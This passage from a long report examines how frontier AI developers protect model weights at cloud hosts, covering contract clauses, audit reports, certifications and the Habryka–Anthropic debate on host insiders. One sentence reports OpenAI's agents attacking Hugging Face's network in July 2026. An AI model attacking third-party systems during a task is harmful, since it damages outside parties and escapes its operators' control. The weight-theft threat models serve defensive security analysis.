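A host's promises do not automatically bind the companies it hires. Lawyers solve this with "flow-down" clauses, which oblige the host to put the same duties into its subcontracts. The Meta agreement requires every subcontractor to expressly accept all of CoreWeave's applicable obligations. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave instead promises that its subcontractors will comply with the security standards, and it accepts liability for their actions as if they were its own.

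CoreWeave removed the list of approved subcontractors, so the public cannot tell whether the list includes the landlords of the buildings CoreWeave rents. OpenAI publishes flow-down rules for companies that provide it with professional services. These rules, *Professional services security measures* (2026), apply to every system, employee and process at those companies that handles confidential data. OpenAI has not published equivalent rules for the companies that host its models.

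A sale of the host could put a rival in charge of the servers. Meta can end its agreement if one of Meta's direct competitors acquires CoreWeave. A change in CoreWeave's control apparently requires OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold. CoreWeave removed a sentence just before this provision, so OpenAI's exact right is unclear.

### Notice of a breach

Under both agreements, the deadline for notice starts when CoreWeave learns of an incident. Such a deadline would not have helped in a case like Storm-0558, in which the State Department noticed the intruders before Microsoft did. CoreWeave must preserve its records and other evidence for OpenAI, which would matter greatly in a dispute over fault.

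The OpenAI agreement's definition of an incident covers unauthorized access to OpenAI's confidential information anywhere, and any break-in at a subcontractor's facility connected with that information. Oddly, it does not clearly cover a break-in at CoreWeave's own building or on its management network unless someone has established that the intruder reached OpenAI's information. A developer would want to hear about such a break-in immediately, because it might find evidence of access that the host missed. The missing exhibit may cover these cases.

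Meta's agreement also bars CoreWeave from telling the press, its suppliers or anyone else about a security incident without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it. Customers have good reasons to want this control, but if other contracts contain similar terms, the absence of any publicly confirmed theft from a host is somewhat weaker evidence that none has happened.

### Suspension, deletion and termination

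The protection against suspension prevents CoreWeave from switching off OpenAI's service to gain an advantage in a dispute, but it also creates a security problem. If an OpenAI model attacked the data center's network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the published terms would give CoreWeave no general right to cut OpenAI off. Even if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave may only seek compensation for the resulting legal claims and may not end the agreement. Meta's contract gives CoreWeave much more freedom to protect its network, and thereby its other customers.

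When a contract ends, the host keeps the disks. CoreWeave must remove all of OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the reserved servers before it sells or transfers them. Under the Meta agreement, copies may remain during the recovery period. Neither agreement's main text requires a certificate of erasure or lets the customer watch the erasure, so the developer's best protection is to encrypt the weights and destroy the key.

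Either side can end these agreements over a serious breach, but only if the other side fails to correct it within a set number of days. This rule works for late payments or slow repairs but poorly for stolen model weights, because a host could correct the breach by fixing the security flaw even though the thief would still have a copy.

### Who pays when security fails

AWS, Microsoft and Google have long limited their liability under standard terms to roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. CoreWeave's standard terms offer only account credits when the service misses its performance targets. Large customers negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave has a general cap on liability and a separate cap for breaches of the security standards. It has no cap for willful misconduct, gross negligence or breaches of confidentiality.

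These categories would produce different results after a theft. If CoreWeave's executives copied the weights, that would be willful misconduct, and OpenAI could sue for the full loss. If hackers got in because CoreWeave forgot to install a patch, CoreWeave would argue that it had only broken the security standards, so the liability cap applied. OpenAI could answer that CoreWeave had also broken its duty of confidentiality, which requires it to protect OpenAI's secrets as carefully as its own most important ones. A New York court's choice between these arguments could change what CoreWeave owed by billions of dollars.

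Meta has less room to argue because, under its agreement, a security failure does not count as a breach of confidentiality, so the separate cap applies. The agreement also excludes lost profits and revenue, which would probably make up most of the harm from a stolen model. OpenAI faces a similar exclusion for an ordinary breach of the security standards, except when an outsider sues OpenAI over the incident. A developer might therefore recover far less than the cap, perhaps only the cost of the investigation, legal notices and fines.

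### The SpaceX agreements

Investors know the price and exit terms of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX but not their security clauses. SpaceX disclosed on May 20, 2026, that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In June, SpaceX amended its prospectus to specify that notice could be given only after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

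By late September the deal had grown to up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which cites Reuters. The October prospectus put the maximum at $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that neither side can now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After those dates, the 90-day rule applies again.

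US Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked SpaceX whether it should have filed the agreements. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, partly because either side could end them easily. It did not file them, so the public cannot see what security SpaceX promised, when it must report a breach or how much it would owe.

Because of the short notice period, Anthropic could leave a careless host within about three months, whereas it owes much of the money in its other computing contracts whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

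But SpaceX can also leave the arrangement. Its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), describes the arrangement as allowing SpaceX to reallocate the capacity to its own projects. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If SpaceX took the capacity back, servers that had held Claude's weights could be training a competitor's model within months. Anthropic would need to erase the servers thoroughly before handing them over, including their firmware and network cards, while also trying to move its work elsewhere.

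### A hypothetical: what a capped penalty deters

The following hypothetical example uses the $1.25 billion monthly fee that SpaceX disclosed in May. The cap and all other figures are assumptions.

Suppose a contract limits the host's liability for a security failure to twelve months' fees. If the developer pays $1.25 billion a month, it can recover at most $15 billion. If losing the model weights costs the developer $50 billion, it bears at least $35 billion of the loss itself.

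The cap also affects what the host does beforehand. Suppose a new security measure would cost the host $200 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. For the developer, the measure is worth 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, so someone should buy it. The host, however, compares the cost with the damages it expects to avoid. It pays damages only if the developer discovers the theft, traces it to this host and proves a breach of contract. The host's expected saving is:

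reduction in the chance of theft × chance that the developer can prove its case × damages

| Chance that the developer can prove its case | Host's yearly saving with a $15 billion cap | Host's yearly saving if it owes the full $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $75 million | $250 million |
| 10% | $15 million | $50 million |

A host that cares only about damages would not buy the $200 million measure under the cap, even if the developer could always prove its case. If the cap were removed, the host would buy the measure if the developer had a 50% chance of proving its case, but not if the chance were 10%. Raising the cap therefore achieves little unless the developer can also detect and trace a theft, which is hard when the host keeps the logs. To make up for a 10% chance of proof, damages would have to be ten times the actual loss, and New York courts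 generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the real harm.

The developer in this example can solve the problem by paying for the measure. Even with a profit margin for the host, it would spend far less than the $500 million it gains. The clause that makes OpenAI pay for stricter security is expensive for OpenAI, but it lets the company that would lose most buy the protection.

A host considering theft compares its gain with the damages multiplied by the chance that the theft is proven. If a stolen model would save a rival host $5 billion of research and the damages would be $50 billion, theft does not pay once that chance exceeds 10%. If damages for willful misconduct were capped at $15 billion, the chance would have to exceed one in three, so the lack of a cap makes theft less attractive.

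### Whether contracts, law and reputation deter hosts

The example leaves out the other consequences of being caught. Under US trade-secret law, a developer can sue whoever took its weights, a court can order the thief to stop using them, and prosecutors can seek prison terms, as they did for Linwei Ding over Google's chip secrets. Executives may fear prison more than a financial loss that shareholders would bear. The law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it. Confidentiality and access clauses help show that a developer took such steps, so they are useful even if it never collects damages under the contract.

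A host would also lose business. One customer, whom SpaceX does not name, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX told the securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because it was explaining why it did not need to file the contracts. If the claim is true, the threat of losing Anthropic's business is a weaker deterrent than the revenue figure suggests, at least while chips are scarce. Other developers might hesitate to rent from a host that had stolen from a customer, but only if the theft became public.

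Owning a stake in an AI developer can deter a host from stealing its models, even if nobody would trace the theft. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%. If a theft reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, a shareholder with 12% would lose $6 billion without any lawsuit.

The opposing view is that these remedies do not recover the weights. A court can order a company to delete its copy, but it cannot find every copy or reach a foreign intelligence service. Damages would also go to the developer, although misuse of a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in the contract.

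Whether a contract deters theft depends on the attacker. Contracts and the law probably deter most executives of an American host, who have assets, careers and freedom to lose, provided that the developer has a realistic chance of finding out. Against a state or a bribed employee, a contract helps mainly by obliging the host to prevent the theft. A developer facing those attackers should therefore care more about terms on staff access, logs and prompt notice than about a higher liability cap.

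### Bargaining when computing is scarce

A developer has to obtain these terms before it signs, and in 2026 hosts were often in the stronger position. A developer without enough capacity to meet paid demand loses revenue while it negotiates over terms such as background checks. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic had been limiting how much customers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, and that the SpaceX deal let it relax those limits. The market research firm IDC (2026) judged that Anthropic had less committed capacity than OpenAI and that its ties to Amazon and Google had not closed the gap.

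The exit terms suggest which side had more bargaining power. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, requested the short term. A smaller developer, Reflection AI, accepted the same 90-day exit after three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), so this looks like SpaceX's usual offer. Google, which rented from SpaceX in June for $920 million a month, also obtained the right to terminate if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google has its own data centers and could more easily do without the deal.

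Developers can still get some security terms despite scarcity. Early notice of an intrusion, preserved logs and a say over subcontractors place little burden on a host. Terms that slow repairs, require new hardware or expose the host to unlimited damages are much harder to get. The developer can offer to pay for some of them, as OpenAI must under its CoreWeave agreement.

Anthropic may not be in a much better position when the notice periods open in early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its conditional or cancelable commitments after September 2027. Much of the computing capacity those commitments cover will probably arrive after that date too. Until it does, leaving SpaceX over security would be expensive, and SpaceX could respond to a threat to leave by giving notice first.

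## What certificates and audits can show

A developer that has negotiated strict security terms with a host still needs to know whether the host keeps them. Remote attestation can confirm what software a server started, but not who can physically enter the data hall. The developer relies on auditors, usually hired by the host, to check most of the terms that attestation can't.

### How a SOC 2 report is made

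A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. A control is any rule or mechanism meant to stop something from going wrong, such as requiring a manager to approve each new badge. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

Hosts normally show these reports only to customers and prospective customers. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* is marked confidential, but ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, published it among the documents of a program for new domains. The report covers 18 colocation buildings in Frankfurt and Düsseldorf during 2023.

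Digital Realty's management described the company's services, chose the criteria and listed the controls that it believed satisfied them. The audit firm Schellman then judged whether the controls were suitable and had worked. Management chose only the security and availability criteria. That makes sense for a landlord that rarely handles customers' data, but a developer should check that a cloud provider's report also covers confidentiality.

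Digital Realty's management also chose which services the auditor, Schellman, would examine: space, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. The report excludes all other services. Schellman's opinion therefore does not cover remote hands, the work that Digital Realty's technicians do inside a tenant's racks, even though the description mentions the team that does it.

Schellman tested controls by questioning staff, watching them follow procedures, and inspecting records and system settings, but it did not try to break in. For many controls it examined only a sample, using professional judgment to choose the sample size. For example, to check that new employees had acknowledged the code of conduct, it looked at signed forms from some of the year's hires. Sampling can show that a procedure usually works, but it is unlikely to catch a single theft, especially one that left no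 record.

When a control passes, the auditor writes "No exceptions noted." Any other wording can mean that the control failed, that it changed, or that nothing happened during the year that would have allowed the auditor to test it. A host can have exceptions and still receive a favorable opinion, because the auditor gives its opinion only "in all material respects". A developer should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion. Digital Realty's responses to exceptions are in a separate section that its auditor, Schellman, did not check.

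According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, a Type 1 report assesses the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report assesses how well they operated over a period. Type 2 is much better evidence, but it only covers a period that has already ended. Schellman, for example, signed its report on 2023 in March 2024. An auditor also can't write a Type 2 report on a new building until it has operated for some months, so a developer may have to move weights there before the report exists.

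### What a carve-out leaves out

Most hosts depend on subcontractors, which auditors call subservice organizations. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* describes two ways a host's audit report can cover them. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the subcontractor's controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor's services and the kinds of controls the host expects it to have, but the auditor does not test those controls. The host's management chooses the method, according to an appendix on the Department of Labor's website. The inclusive method is uncommon, according to *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide from the compliance company Strike Graph.

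DC BLOX's *SOC 3 for Service Organizations Report* (2025) shows how much a carve-out can remove from an audit. A SOC 3 report is a shorter, public version that omits the detailed test results. DC BLOX runs data centers in the southeastern United States and hires Weiser Security Services to guard them and watch the cameras. Guards are one of the main reasons to read a landlord's report, but the auditor did not examine whether Weiser's guards patrol, monitor the video or check visitors' identification. The auditor's favorable opinion applies only if the guards did their job.

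The opinion also assumes that customers carry out their own security duties. DC BLOX lists eight, including supervising their staff, reporting suspected breaches immediately and disposing properly of data and equipment. A developer that overlooks this list might assume that the data center operator destroys its old disks.

A favorable audit opinion doesn't mean that everything is up to date. DC BLOX's software list includes a network monitor that runs on Ubuntu 16.04, an operating system whose free support ended in 2021. DC BLOX may have paid for extended updates, but a customer would have to ask whether it did.

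With carve-outs, a landlord with hundreds of tenants can hire one auditor and give every tenant the same report, instead of admitting each tenant's auditor. The method works if someone obtains and reads the report on the landlord or other subcontractor. Schellman recommends checking whether the subcontractor received a clean opinion, whether the auditor noted relevant exceptions, and which duties the subcontractor leaves to its customers.

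Cloud companies that rent their data halls often rely on such reports. Flexential's SOC 3 report names Equinix as the subservice organization that houses its cloud equipment in Europe. For physical security, DigitalOcean's *Infrastructure Security* refers to the certifications of its colocation providers. According to the company's *Trust Controls*, staff vet suppliers by reading their compliance reports or sending them questionnaires. If a neocloud relies on its landlord's audit report in the same way, a developer using that neocloud depends on how well the neocloud read the report, which is itself based on a sample of the landlord's records.

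Another AICPA examination, for cybersecurity risk management, does not allow this gap. A company's management is responsible for every control in its security program, including those that outside firms operate, and must describe them all. A developer with enough leverage could ask its host to undergo this examination.

### A clean report from a neocloud that rents its hall

Suppose a neocloud has a Type 2 report on security with no exceptions. It rents its data hall, and its report carves out the landlord. The landlord's report leaves out remote hands, as Digital Realty's does, and carves out the guards, as DC BLOX's does. The table shows where a developer would find evidence about each risk to its weights.

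| Risk | The neocloud's report | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer misuses an administrator account | Covers how the neocloud grants, reviews and removes access | Logs of the engineer's commands |
| Another tenant gets through the network | Covers the isolation controls that the neocloud listed | A penetration test |
| The neocloud installs a security fix late | Covers whether it followed its own patching rules | Software and firmware versions on the servers |
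| An intruder enters the hall | Leaves it to the landlord's report | The landlord's report, site visits |
| A guard admits an accomplice | Leaves it to the landlord's report, which also carves it out | The guard company's report, if there is one |
| The landlord's technician tampers with a server | Leaves it to the landlord's report, which omits remote hands | Work orders, rack alarms |
| A failed disk leaves with weights on it | Covers the neocloud's disposal procedure, if listed | Disk counts, certificates of destruction |
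| A thief uses a developer's stolen password | Leaves it to the customer | The developer's own audit |
| Someone attaches a device to a server's memory | Omits it | Research on the chips, rack alarms |
| Executives order staff to copy the weights | Omits it | Logs that the developer keeps itself |

The neocloud's audit report is most useful for showing whether the company neglects routine security work. DC BLOX, for instance, reviews access to its systems every quarter. A similar review might have led Microsoft to remove the old test account that Midnight Blizzard used to break in. But an auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so a neocloud with a slow patching schedule could pass if it kept to that schedule.

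An audit report gives the least assurance against the most capable attackers. Auditors list "the circumvention of controls" among the limits of any system of controls, and a host's executives are best placed to get around them.

### ISO 27001, FedRAMP and the Impact Levels

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification assesses its own risks, chooses controls and records its reasons for leaving out any that the standard lists. A certification body then audits how the company manages security, normally in full every three years with smaller checks in between. The certificate shows that the company manages its risks methodically, but two certified companies can accept very different risks.

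FedRAMP is the US government's program for assessing cloud services that federal agencies use. In June 2026 it issued new rules that replaced "authorization" with "certification" and renamed the High level "Class D", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The Defense Department has its own scale for cloud services. Impact Level 5 covers its more sensitive unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

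| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP Class D | Impact Levels 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that the host describes | Sites and activities named in the certificate | One named cloud service | One named cloud service for military use |
| Who assesses | Accounting firm | Certification body | Independent assessor, then FedRAMP | Independent assessor, then the Defense Department |
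| Staff rules | The host's own | The host's own, with screening among the standard controls | Screening before access, no general citizenship rule | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents at 5, security clearances at 6 |
| Attacker assumed | None specified | Whichever the host considers | None specified, since the class depends on the harm a breach could do | None specified, though foreign spies are an obvious concern |

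None of these schemes translates into a RAND security level, because RAND's levels start with an attacker, while the government schemes start with the sensitivity of the data and prescribe controls for it (last row). Under the new rules, FedRAMP's classes indicate the scope and depth of the assessment material, "not overall security quality", according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*.

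Scope matters as much for FedRAMP as it does for SOC 2. A FedRAMP certification may cover a cloud service's whole stack or only parts of it, according to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. AWS tells its government customers that each agency using a certified service must still issue its own approval for the system it builds there.

The Defense Department's staff rules are the strictest of the four, but Microsoft's digital escorts met them only formally. A developer that wants similar protection should ask whether any assessor has checked how the host applies its staff rules in practice.

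### Which hosts hold which certificates

Amazon's FedRAMP certification level differs by service. Its general US cloud regions are at Class C, formerly Moderate, and only GovCloud, its separate regions for government work, is at Class D, according to a list that AWS updated in November 2026. The official FedRAMP register also lists the general regions at Class C, in an entry that dates from 2013. A developer that keeps weights in the general regions cannot assume that GovCloud's controls protect those weights.

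A copy of the official Impact Level register on the DoD Cyber Exchange, from May 2025 or earlier, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle at both Level 5 and Level 6. Google had software services at Level 5, but its Level 6 service was permitted only for testing. The register lists no neoclouds. Some entries will have changed since then.

CoreWeave said in October 2025 that it would seek FedRAMP approval (CoreWeave, 2025). No neocloud had yet obtained it, according to Spheron's *FedRAMP GPU Cloud AI*, a 2026 buyer's guide from a competing GPU company. A neocloud that wants Class D can either use FedRAMP's older process, which will stop accepting new certifications on June 11, 2027, or wait for its replacement. The replacement opened for Classes B and C in August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), but for Class D it will begin with a pilot, which FedScoop reports is due by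 March 2027.

Commercial certificates are now common. In early 2025, the first ClusterMAX ranking put some GPU clouds in its lowest class for lacking SOC 2 or ISO 27001, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. By 2026, nine neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius, had some form of SOC 2 report, according to Spheron's *SOC 2 Compliant GPU Cloud Providers*. Merely having a report therefore no longer distinguishes one neocloud from another.

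CoreWeave's *Trust Center* also lists ISO 27001 and two related standards, ISO 27017 for cloud services and ISO 27018 for personal data in public clouds. ISO 27018 adds little protection for model weights, which are not normally personal data. CoreWeave supplies the detailed reports on request. DigitalOcean's *Certification Reports and Resources* is more useful in one respect, because it lists certificates by data center.

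### The right to inspect

A certificate covers the same questions for every customer, so a developer with questions of its own needs audit rights in its contract. These rights can take several forms.

Document review is the cheapest kind of audit, but it covers only what the host has written down. The developer reads the host's patch records, staff-screening rules, penetration-test summaries and lists of people with access. It can compare the access lists with support tickets and ask why a particular engineer needed an account.

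On a site visit, the developer's staff can check whether the building matches the paperwork, looking for racks without alarms, blind spots in camera coverage and disks awaiting disposal. Hosts usually want notice, which gives them time to fix problems beforehand. A right to visit without notice is more useful but harder to obtain.

A penetration test is the best way to find out whether an attack would work. The contract has to specify what the testers may attack, because a test limited to the developer's own servers would miss the management network, the provider's support staff and the guards. It should also require the provider to fix the weaknesses the testers find and let them try again.

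The terms for inspection after a breach need the most careful wording. The developer's investigators need logs, disk images and interviews before the host wipes the servers and returns them to service. Microsoft could not explain the Storm-0558 key theft even with full access to its own systems, and an outside investigator who arrives weeks late has a poorer chance of explaining a breach.

Providers with many tenants have good reasons to resist inspections by customers. An inspector looking for one customer's data might see another's, and a penetration test on a shared network could interrupt everyone's work. If every customer sent its own team, a large cloud would have inspectors on site all year. Detailed findings would also help an attacker who stole them. A less respectable reason is that an inspector might find a problem the provider would have to fix or disclose.

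Most of these objections are much weaker at a site with one tenant. A developer that leases a whole campus has no other tenants to disturb, so it can reasonably ask for surprise visits and tests of the guards. At a shared cloud, a group of customers could hire one trusted auditor, or the provider could build an identical test system for them to attack. SF Compute already tests suppliers' clusters before accepting them, so some providers will agree to testing when a sale depends on it.

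### How European banks obtain audit rights

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to include such rights in their contracts with technology suppliers.

If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate with on-site inspections. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Banks may share an audit or use certificates, but under the act's detailed rules they may not rely on certificates and suppliers' reports alone over time.

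Regulators also select some institutions for tests in which hired testers imitate real attackers on live systems. These tests normally take place at least every three years. Suppliers within the scope of a test must take part, and several banks can run a test together. European supervisors can inspect suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system.

The act gives each bank leverage it would not have alone, because a cloud company that refused these terms would lose much of the European financial market. DigitalOcean, a fairly small cloud company, says it responded by offering eligible customers a standard DORA addendum and hiring Schellman to audit its environment (DigitalOcean, 2025). This is efficient, but it also shows how customers with a right to inspect can end up relying on an auditor's report again.

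The act is also limited as a template for AI rules because its main aim is to keep financial services running. A host could recover from every outage on schedule while a spy copied a model. An AI version would need to give investigators access to staff records, repair logs and the management network, and to cover leased campuses as well as clouds.

### Proposals for AI security audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine information security, including the risk of model theft, as well as misuse and other dangers. They would see confidential material and assess the whole organization, including its computing hardware.

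The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, a host's audit could expire when a new company takes over its repairs.

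These audits cover developers, and a developer cannot admit an auditor to a building it does not control. Unless the developer's contracts with hosts include audit rights, the auditor would have to treat each host as a carve-out.

In their July 2026 security agenda, Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked audit methods for AI companies seventh in importance. The agenda calls for standard procedures that test what a company has built, software that continuously checks access to model weights, and rules to keep auditors independent. It also suggests borrowing from nuclear regulation, where the US regulator keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor. A permanent inspector at a data center could watch routine repairs throughout the year, which an annual visit does not allow.

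The agenda discloses that some of its authors could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, audits and simulated attacks to AI companies, and two of them are co-founders with shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. RAND arranged reviews by people without a financial interest and asked them to look for bias in the method and the recommendations. That is a serious safeguard, but the workshop had only 14 participants, so the rankings are best read as the views of a small group of specialists. The case for independent testing does not depend on the rankings, since SemiAnalysis found flaws in neoclouds without using the agenda.

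Because no commercial team can fully imitate the most capable states, the agenda proposes giving testers in simulated attacks a head start: an insider's password, entry to the building, detailed knowledge of the systems, and the network access that an undiscovered flaw would provide. After the test, the company would have perhaps two weeks to fix urgent problems before the testers returned. Gekker and colleagues argue that government teams with access to intelligence could run these tests better than private ones.

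They also want researchers to study whether audits work, by checking whether different assessors reach the same conclusions about the same company and whether companies with good results suffer fewer incidents. The second question will be hard to answer for the theft of model weights, because a company that failed to detect a theft would be counted as having had none.

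## How developers' policies and the law treat hosts

The most specific public standards an auditor could use to judge a company's security for model weights are those that developers have set for themselves. These standards usually name the kinds of thief the developer intends to stop. In November 2025, Anthropic's critics and employees argued in public over whether its standard covered theft by the companies that host Claude.

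### What Anthropic promised in 2025

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It sorted those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which are separate from RAND's security levels. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution.

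To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the standard, which covers theft by criminal hackers, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights".

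On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the policy's exclusion for insiders, which had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It therefore concluded that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal the model made little difference to the risk.

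Anthropic did not exempt hosts from the standard. In the May 2025 report, it required outside partners to apply equivalent controls, including access logs, penetration tests and protection against their own insiders. It also listed attacks on cloud providers among the ways someone might steal its models. Its description of physical attacks covers office break-ins and pressure on employees but does not mention data centers. The report does not show whether Anthropic also considered theft by the host itself.

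### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this possibility in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He sent Anthropic a similar text a month or two before publishing, and published on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. He starts from the premise that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its computing providers.

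Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no reason to exclude teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He argued that these teams could hardly all be among the ten or so groups exempt from the promise, because many other organizations have as much hacking skill. Claude was available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so he inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centers. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since a cloud company can forward requests to servers elsewhere.

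An executive at one of these companies could then give such a team physical access to a server running Claude. For example, staff could alter the entry records or quietly direct a new Claude server to a machine the team controlled. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof entry records at these sites. He believed that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its policy.

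He complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised, but he did not call its choice of hosts especially reckless. In a postscript, he wrote that he suspected Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's and might be vulnerable to a wider range of attackers, though he was not confident of this.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 14 change addressed the concern.

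Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the threat was out of scope because of that change. He doubted the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data center even if that standard excluded a host's executives. But a customer who read only Clinton's reply might have thought the standard included them.

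### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky's answer depends on treating some people at a host as Anthropic's insiders. He cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which he thought supported defining insiders by authorized access rather than by employer. He thought this category made sense because people with authorized access are hard to guard against wherever they work, and a company already has its own reasons to keep their number small.

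Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the policy this way. He guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders under the broad definition, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought that most people in the category would be Anthropic's own staff, and that its partners did not have thousands of people with authorized access to the weights.

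They were counting different groups. Very few people at a host have permission to open Claude's weights, but many more can reach the machines that process them, and the policy's definition refers to the machines. Karnofsky later wrote that he had been thinking of permission to access the weights, and that he was not sure why the policy was worded differently, even after asking colleagues. He said he counted a partner's employees who could physically reach the machines without this permission among the attackers Anthropic had to stop. His impression was that it could stop them, although he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

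Karnofsky understood Anthropic's promise to cover a bribed technician at Amazon. The unresolved question was whether it also covered the executives above that technician. Habryka suggested that Anthropic either explicitly exempt the major hosts or replace the word "insider", and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

The text of the policy supports Habryka's reading better. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers, and Anthropic referred to employees when it explained the May 14 change. Under the broad reading, an executive could also turn a spy into an excluded insider by granting them access to a server, so the commitment to withstand corporate espionage would mean very little at the companies best placed to carry it out. Habryka estimated about a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him.

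### Whether a host could take the weights

Even if the promise covered the host, Anthropic would have broken it only if its defenses were too weak. Dave Kasten made this point in a related discussion, arguing that few cloud customers have an arrangement that requires no trust in the provider, so companies rely on "compensating controls", safeguards that make up for the missing protection. As he understood it, Claude ran in locked-down enclaves that received keys only when needed, inside buildings designed to limit what a dishonest employee could do. He wanted Habryka to name a specific kind of attack and explain why these controls would not stop it.

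Habryka described an executive who orders someone to tamper with a server and read the weights from its memory. He also cited Anthropic and Pattern Labs' paper on confidential inference, arguing that Anthropic would not have called for such protections if its hosts already had all of them. Another participant answered that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon staff no way to read a customer's data, even if they can enter the room.

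Kasten was right that an outsider cannot judge controls inadequate without examining them. Habryka inferred Anthropic's arrangements from what cloud companies offer to everyone, and Anthropic may have negotiated something better. But the evidence on physical attacks supports Habryka's view. NCC Group's review of Nitro did not cover physical security, and the cheap attacks on Intel and AMD processors in 2025 required the kind of access that a host's management can grant. So a determined host could probably take weights from an ordinary cloud server, though nobody has publicly shown this for a server running Claude.

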